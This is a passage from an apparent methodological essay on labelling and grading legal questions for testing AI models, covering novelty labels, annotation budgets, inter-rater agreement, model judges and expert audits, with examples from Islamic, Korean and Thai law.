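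The date matters even for law that looks stable. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) built a test from South Korea's fire-safety regulations, including a code that a 2022 reform had split in two. They found that commercial search engines often ranked pages on the old code highest because those pages had collected more clicks. Models trained on older text often stated obsolete standards. Chae and colleagues therefore collected the law as it stood on 30 April 2025.

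### Why "novel" is the costliest label

Annotators can show that a question is disputed by citing two conflicting fatwas. They cannot show that a question is novel with so little evidence, because a single ruling anywhere in the tradition would disprove it. Calling a question "settled" is also a sweeping claim, since it implies that no recognised jurist dissents. But on old questions, jurists searched for dissent centuries ago and recorded the results in books of consensus.

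A ruling on the two copies might appear in an Urdu fatwa from Karachi, a Turkish council's decision or the judgment of a Gulf commercial court. Few jurists can read all of these. Software can help, but *IslamicLegalBench* notes that some Shi'i and Zahiri works are less available in machine-readable form, so a keyword search is most likely to miss rulings from those schools. It would also miss a fatwa that describes the same sale in different words.

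Simple arithmetic shows how much an empty search proves. Suppose that half of the candidate questions actually have a ruling somewhere, and that a jurist's search finds an existing ruling 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a ruling exists is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 17\%$$

Of 40 questions labelled novel after one search, about 7 would have the wrong label. A second, independent search with the same success rate would reduce the chance of a wrong label to about 4%, or one or two of the 40 questions. But two jurists who use the same databases will miss the same rulings, so the tester should have the second jurist search different collections in different languages.

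A tester can measure how often the jurists find a ruling when one exists. The test set already needs obscure questions as controls, and the tester knows where the rulings on those are. If the tester mixes 30 of them into the list and the jurists find rulings for 24, their search succeeds about 80% of the time.

Publishing the novel questions would let anyone report a ruling that the jurists missed. It would also put the questions, and any discussion of them, into future models' training data. *IslamicLegalBench* keeps 80% of its items private to avoid this kind of contamination. A tester could publish a few questions and use the reports to estimate how many of the private ones are mislabelled.

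### A labour budget

The budget below is for testing eight models on 300 questions, 60 of them candidates for the "novel" label. All the times are assumptions.

| Task | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Label the questions | 300 questions × 3 scholars × 20 minutes | 300 |
| Search further for rulings on the "novel" candidates | 60 questions × 6 hours | 360 |
| Resolve disagreements over labels | 60 questions × 3 scholars × 30 minutes | 90 |
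| Grade the answers | 8 models × 300 answers × 2 scholars × 5 minutes | 400 |
| Resolve disagreements over grades | 240 answers × 1 scholar × 10 minutes | 40 |
| **First round** | | **1,190** |
| Repeat the search a year later | 60 questions × 2 hours | 120 |

The first round would take one person about 30 working weeks. The further search on the 60 "novel" candidates would take longer than labelling all 300 questions, because an annotator can look up the schools' positions on touch in 20 minutes but needs far longer to establish that no ruling exists.

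Updating the sheet after a ruling is quick. If jurists issued rulings on 6 of the 60 questions within a year, three scholars could relabel those questions in 6 hours. Most of the work of keeping the labels current is searching again for rulings on the other 54.

Grading must be repeated for every new model and takes 50 hours per model, not counting time spent resolving disagreements. If the tester asks each question 20 times to see whether the answers vary, grading takes 20 times as long, and two scholars would need 8,000 hours to grade the eight models. Testers therefore have the most to gain from saving labour on grading.

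### Agreement among experts

When several jurists label the same questions, the tester needs to know how far they agree. The raw percentage of matching labels is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two jurists each call 20 of 100 questions novel, and only 10 of these are the same questions. They agree on those 10 and on the 70 that neither calls novel, so their labels match 80% of the time. But if each had picked 20 questions at random, their labels would still match about 68% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

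$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.38$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

*Krippendorff's alpha* has a similar scale but works for any number of raters. It can also account for how far apart scores are, so that 7 and 8 count as closer than 1 and 8. It is negative when raters disagree more than they would by chance. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.67 as the usual minimum for reliable annotation.

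Low agreement among legal annotators can mean that the question is disputed, though testers often attribute it to careless annotators or a vague manual. A Hanafi and a Shafi'i jurist will disagree about whether touch between a man and a woman breaks ritual purity, however carefully they work. If the tester asks instead whether the schools dispute the point, both will say yes. The tester should therefore measure agreement on the status of the question rather than on the ruling.

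If the jurists disagree about the status, the tester should ask for their evidence. One jurist may have found a ruling that the others missed, which settles the matter. They may differ over whether a law professor's article counts as a ruling, which the tester should settle by checking the list of recognised authorities. Or they may differ over whether an existing rule plainly covers the case, as jurists could have over the moon-sighting telegrams, and that disagreement is evidence that the question is novel.

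A single gap in the instructions can lower agreement, as *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) shows for Thailand's bar exam. In the study, 42 law students and legal practitioners and 8 language models wrote answers to three commercial law questions. Three examiners, who had also written the questions and the official answers, graded the answers from 0 to 10 under the Bar Council's official regulation. They did not know that any of the candidates were models.

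All three examiners graded the same 15 answers, and their agreement (alpha) was only 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.71. Alpha was 0.75 on two of the questions and −0.34 on the third. The disagreement came mainly from three answers that reached the correct conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. The regulation doesn't specify how to grade such an answer. One examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. Without them, alpha would have been 0.73.

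The instructions for grading legal answers from models will have similar gaps. Suppose a model replies, "I know of no ruling on this, but the sale is void." One jurist might call the conclusion overstated, and another might think the opening words make it tentative enough. A trial round on a few dozen answers would reveal this gap in the instructions before the jurists spend 400 hours grading. The tester should then write a rule for such replies and report agreement between jurists separately for settled, disputed and novel questions.

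### The annotation of *IslamicLegalBench*

The reference answers in *IslamicLegalBench* come from one expert, an associate professor of law. Elmahjub and colleagues surveyed 60 works and chose 38 for their standing within a school and their range of topics and periods. The professor read all 38 and extracted 271 question-and-answer pairs. The team then turned these into 749 items under the professor's supervision, with 31 used as worked examples for prompts and 718 as the test. They did not measure agreement on the extraction because they considered it unnecessary when answers come directly from authoritative sources.

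That is reasonable for many of the items. Any jurist can check the cited page of the Hanafi manual and count Abu Hanifa's conditions for a forward sale. It is less reasonable when the answer goes beyond the text. In the published answer on selling one debt for another, the expert writes that the text "implies" an exception. In the example of the car the seller has not yet bought, the expert had to apply a general principle to facts the text doesn't mention. A second jurist might have drawn a different inference from either text. Elmahjub and colleagues also acknowledge that sorting the tasks by difficulty was subjective.

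A second annotator might also have caught some slips. *Sharh al-Tajrid*, a Zaydi commentary, appears twice in the list of sources, under authors who died in 1437 and 1645. In one task, models must name a book's author from its title alone, so a question about this title would have two acceptable answers.

To measure agreement on grading, the team had two experts in Islamic law grade the same 140 replies from the moderate and high tiers, without seeing each other's grades or those of o3, the model judge. The experts' kappa was 0.73 for the scores and 0.72 for whether a reply contained a hallucination. On the scores, o3's kappa was 0.78 with one expert and 0.84 with the other, so it agreed with each expert more closely than they agreed with each other.

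This is good evidence that o3 can compare replies with these reference answers, but it doesn't show that the answers are right, because the experts and o3 all graded against the same ones. The sample also excludes the low tier, which makes up 71% of the benchmark. A tester can therefore use the benchmark to check whether models know what particular books contain, but its method would be inadequate for labelling novel questions, because the only evidence that a question was novel would be a single expert's failure to find a ruling.

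### Labels that already exist

Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) present *LegalBench*, a collection of 162 legal reasoning tasks. They note that legal datasets have required either extraordinary funding or a "natural" source of existing annotations. They spread the work by inviting legal professionals to contribute tasks and become co-authors. Jurists from different schools could share the work on a test of Islamic law in the same way, but the result would depend on who volunteered. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that *LegalBench* leans towards American law.

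A split court judgment supplies much of what an annotator has to record, including the fact that the judges disagreed, both positions, which one prevailed and the date. The majority and the dissent often criticise each other's analogies too, so the annotator can record the defects without having to work them out. But judges usually address only the arguments the parties raised, so a scholar may still have to add other positions.

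A resolution from an Islamic law academy gives only a ruling, its conditions and a date, so a scholar still has to search for councils that disagree. An annotator who had only the Malaysian decision on cryptocurrency would not know that the question is disputed.

Government agencies also answer legal questions from the public. Chae and colleagues collected 876 questions sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency through a petition website, along with the agency's replies. The replies name the relevant laws but don't link to them, so software suggested matching provisions and all the authors independently reviewed each one. The answers were free, but matching them to the law took considerable work. A tester could reuse fatwa councils' published answers in the same way, though only for settled and disputed questions.

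Chae and colleagues also had GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions to test whether models abstain. Each question could be answered only with two linked provisions, so when a model is given just one of them, the correct choice is "cannot be answered". Models adapted to the legal domain were more likely to invent an answer then.

GPT-4o wrote 5,091 questions, of which only 3,395 were kept. Some were removed for faulty formatting or phrasing, 1,076 because they could be answered from the first provision alone, and 58 because they could not be answered even with both. The last two groups made up about a quarter of the otherwise usable questions. The failure rate would probably be higher for a model asked to write novel legal questions, because jurists would have to check each question against a whole tradition instead of two provisions.

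Lee and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to turn 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments into "issue trees", which serve as detailed grading rubrics. In one example, the beneficiaries of an insurance policy claim payment for a man's death. The policy covers only sudden, fortuitous and external accidents, so each of these conditions becomes an issue under the main claim. Whether the cause was external depends in turn on whether the man choked or had an existing medical condition. Each issue includes the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion.

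A reply can earn 10 points: 5 for predicting the outcome, 2 for covering the issues and 3 for deciding them as the court did. Lee and colleagues manually corrected the 300 cases in the test set. They excluded cases where judges have discretion over the outcome, such as the length of a prison sentence.

Jurists would have to write the issue tree for the two-copies question, because no court has written one. They could list issues such as whether a program can be an agent and whether two copies count as one or two, but they would have to leave the conclusions open. The 8 points that depend on the court's answers would therefore need a different basis, such as whether the model gives reasons and words each conclusion tentatively enough.

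### Rubrics applied by model judges

Two groups of lawyers and ten model judges graded replies to 44 of Lee and colleagues' cases. The lawyers agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.87. The GPT and Gemini judges' agreement with the lawyers ranged from 0.62 to 0.74, while that of the small open-weights model Gemma 3 4B was only 0.20. Lee and colleagues examined Gemini 2.0 Flash's errors in detail and found that it was too lenient. It sometimes gave credit for a legal concept that only resembled the right one. On the two-copies question, such a judge might accept a reply that cites the rule on an agent who sells to himself instead of the rule on one agent acting for both sides.

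Lee and colleagues found that model judges agreed more with one another when they graded each reply issue by issue than when they gave it a single score from 0 to 10 with the full judgment available for reference. A tester could therefore turn the annotation sheet into small yes-or-no checks, such as "Does the reply say that no ruling is known?" and "Does it state its conclusion without qualification?"

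Agreement among model judges can hide disagreement among experts. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 26 model judges the same questions, regulation, official answers and candidates' answers that the Thai examiners had. The three judges they studied most closely had an alpha of 0.77, compared with 0.36 for the examiners. On the ten answers to the two uncontested questions, both groups had an alpha of 0.75. The table shows the scores for the three answers that divided the examiners.

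| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Examiners' average | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5.0 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

None of the 26 judges reproduced examiner A's strict reading. The average scores of 22 judges on these three answers were in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and those of 3 others were between that range and examiner A's. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, averaging 2.3, came close to examiner A.

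Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that the model judges converge on the majority's reading. The scores in the table fit that conclusion only loosely, since five of the nine model scores are below 6, the lowest score from either lenient examiner. The three models identified the missing section every time. They rated the first answer's reasoning "acceptable", although examiner A called it "unusable" and the other two examiners called it "good".

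The examiners' average for that answer is 5.3, a score that none of them would have given. Measured against that average, a judge that gives 5.5 seems almost perfect. Testers who choose the judge closest to the average will reject one that shares examiner A's reading, and the remaining judges' scores will not show that the examiners disagreed. On the touch question, a judge chosen to match two Hanafi jurists and one Shafi'i jurist might mark the Shafi'i ruling as an error.

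The study is narrow, with only three contested answers to one question and a single strict examiner. Claude 4.6 Opus was both a judge and one of the five candidates that every examiner graded, so it graded its own answers. Still, the result shows that close agreement among model judges doesn't guarantee agreement among experts.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik-11B on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The exam has an official examining committee and two parts, each worth 100 points. The first part has 50 multiple-choice questions, and the second gives candidates two hours to write a judgment on a case. Karp and colleagues had refined their systems on five past exams, and some of the systems could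 look up legal sources.

The models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written part. Model judges' grades for the written answers often differed from the committee's. Karp and colleagues argue that average correctness isn't enough in law, where every answer has to be right. Three models and one specialised exam aren't enough to support the claim in their title, and newer model judges may do better.

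Model judges seem to do best when they only have to compare a reply with an answer experts have already set, as in *IslamicLegalBench*. They seem less reliable when assessing the quality of a whole legal argument. Comparing a reply with the firmest acceptable wording is closer to the first task, so model judges might do it well once jurists have supplied that wording, though none of these studies tested this.

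### Expert audits of a sample

A tester can have a model judge grade every answer and ask experts to check a sample. Two scholars could check 240 of the 2,400 budgeted answers in 40 hours, while checking all of them would take 400 hours.

The audit can also correct the judge's overall results. Suppose the judge marks 600 answers as overstated and 1,800 as not overstated, and the scholars check 120 from each group. They agree with 108 of the 120 overstatements (90%), but find that 12 of the other 120 (10%) are also overstated. The estimated number of overstated answers is then

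$$600 \times 0.9 + 1{,}800 \times 0.1 = 720$$

The corrected rate is 30% (95% confidence interval roughly 26% to 34%), compared with the judge's 25%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the larger group, the answers that the judge passed, so the tester could reduce it by checking more of them.

This sample contains only about 30 answers from each model, which is too few to rank them, because the uncertainty for a single model would be about 12 percentage points either way. The tester also can't safely apply the overall correction to every model, because the judge might be more lenient towards some, such as those from its own developer.

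Audits are less useful for checking whether questions are novel. If scholars recheck 10 questions labelled novel and find existing rulings on 2, roughly a fifth of the remaining labels may also be wrong, but the tester won't know which ones. The scholars would then have to search again for rulings on every remaining question.
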